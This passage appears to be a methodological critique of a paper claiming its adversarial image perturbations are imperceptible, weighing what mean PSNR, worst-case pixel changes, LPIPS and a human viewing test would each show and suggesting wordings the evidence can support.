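| The spread | The lowest PSNR is 36 dB | No picture is much worse than the average |
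| The spread | Ten pictures have a PSNR of 20 dB | Those ten have an RMS of 25.5 steps and need inspection |
| The largest change | 4 steps in every picture | The change is faint, and in a picture at 37 dB it covers at least 81% of the values |
| The largest change | 255 steps | Ten pixels may have gone from black to white, which alone gives 37 dB |
| LPIPS, with harmless edits | About the same as JPEG at quality 95 | By this measure, the change is as small as a near-lossless re-encoding |
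| The worst pictures | Grain is visible in several skies | The claim is false for those pictures |
| A viewing test | None | The paper has no direct evidence about what people notice |

The common error of setting MAX to 255 for values between 0 and 1 can't explain the figure, because the correct PSNR would then be −11.1 dB, which is impossible for valid pictures. Rounding can't explain much either, since rounding a 37 dB picture to the nearest step could only move its PSNR to between 35.9 and 38.3 dB.

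The paper's current evidence supports no stronger claim than "The mean PSNR between the clean and adversarial images was 37 dB." If the answers about the spread and the largest change are reassuring, the authors could write, "No value changed by more than 4 steps, and every picture had a PSNR of at least 36 dB." With the LPIPS comparison, they could add that the change was about as large, measured by LPIPS, as that from re-encoding a picture as a JPEG at quality 95. If they inspected the 60 worst pictures and found no visible change, they could report that too, provided they said that they did the inspection themselves.

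A claim that a change is imperceptible needs evidence from viewers. An adequate report would be: "Forty people compared clean and adversarial images side by side on desktop monitors, at 100% zoom and a distance of about 60 cm, with ten seconds per pair. They picked out the adversarial image in 52% of 1,000 trials, where guessing would give 50%." Researchers with this result could call the change imperceptible under those conditions, and a reader with a larger screen or more time would know that the claim might not hold for them.
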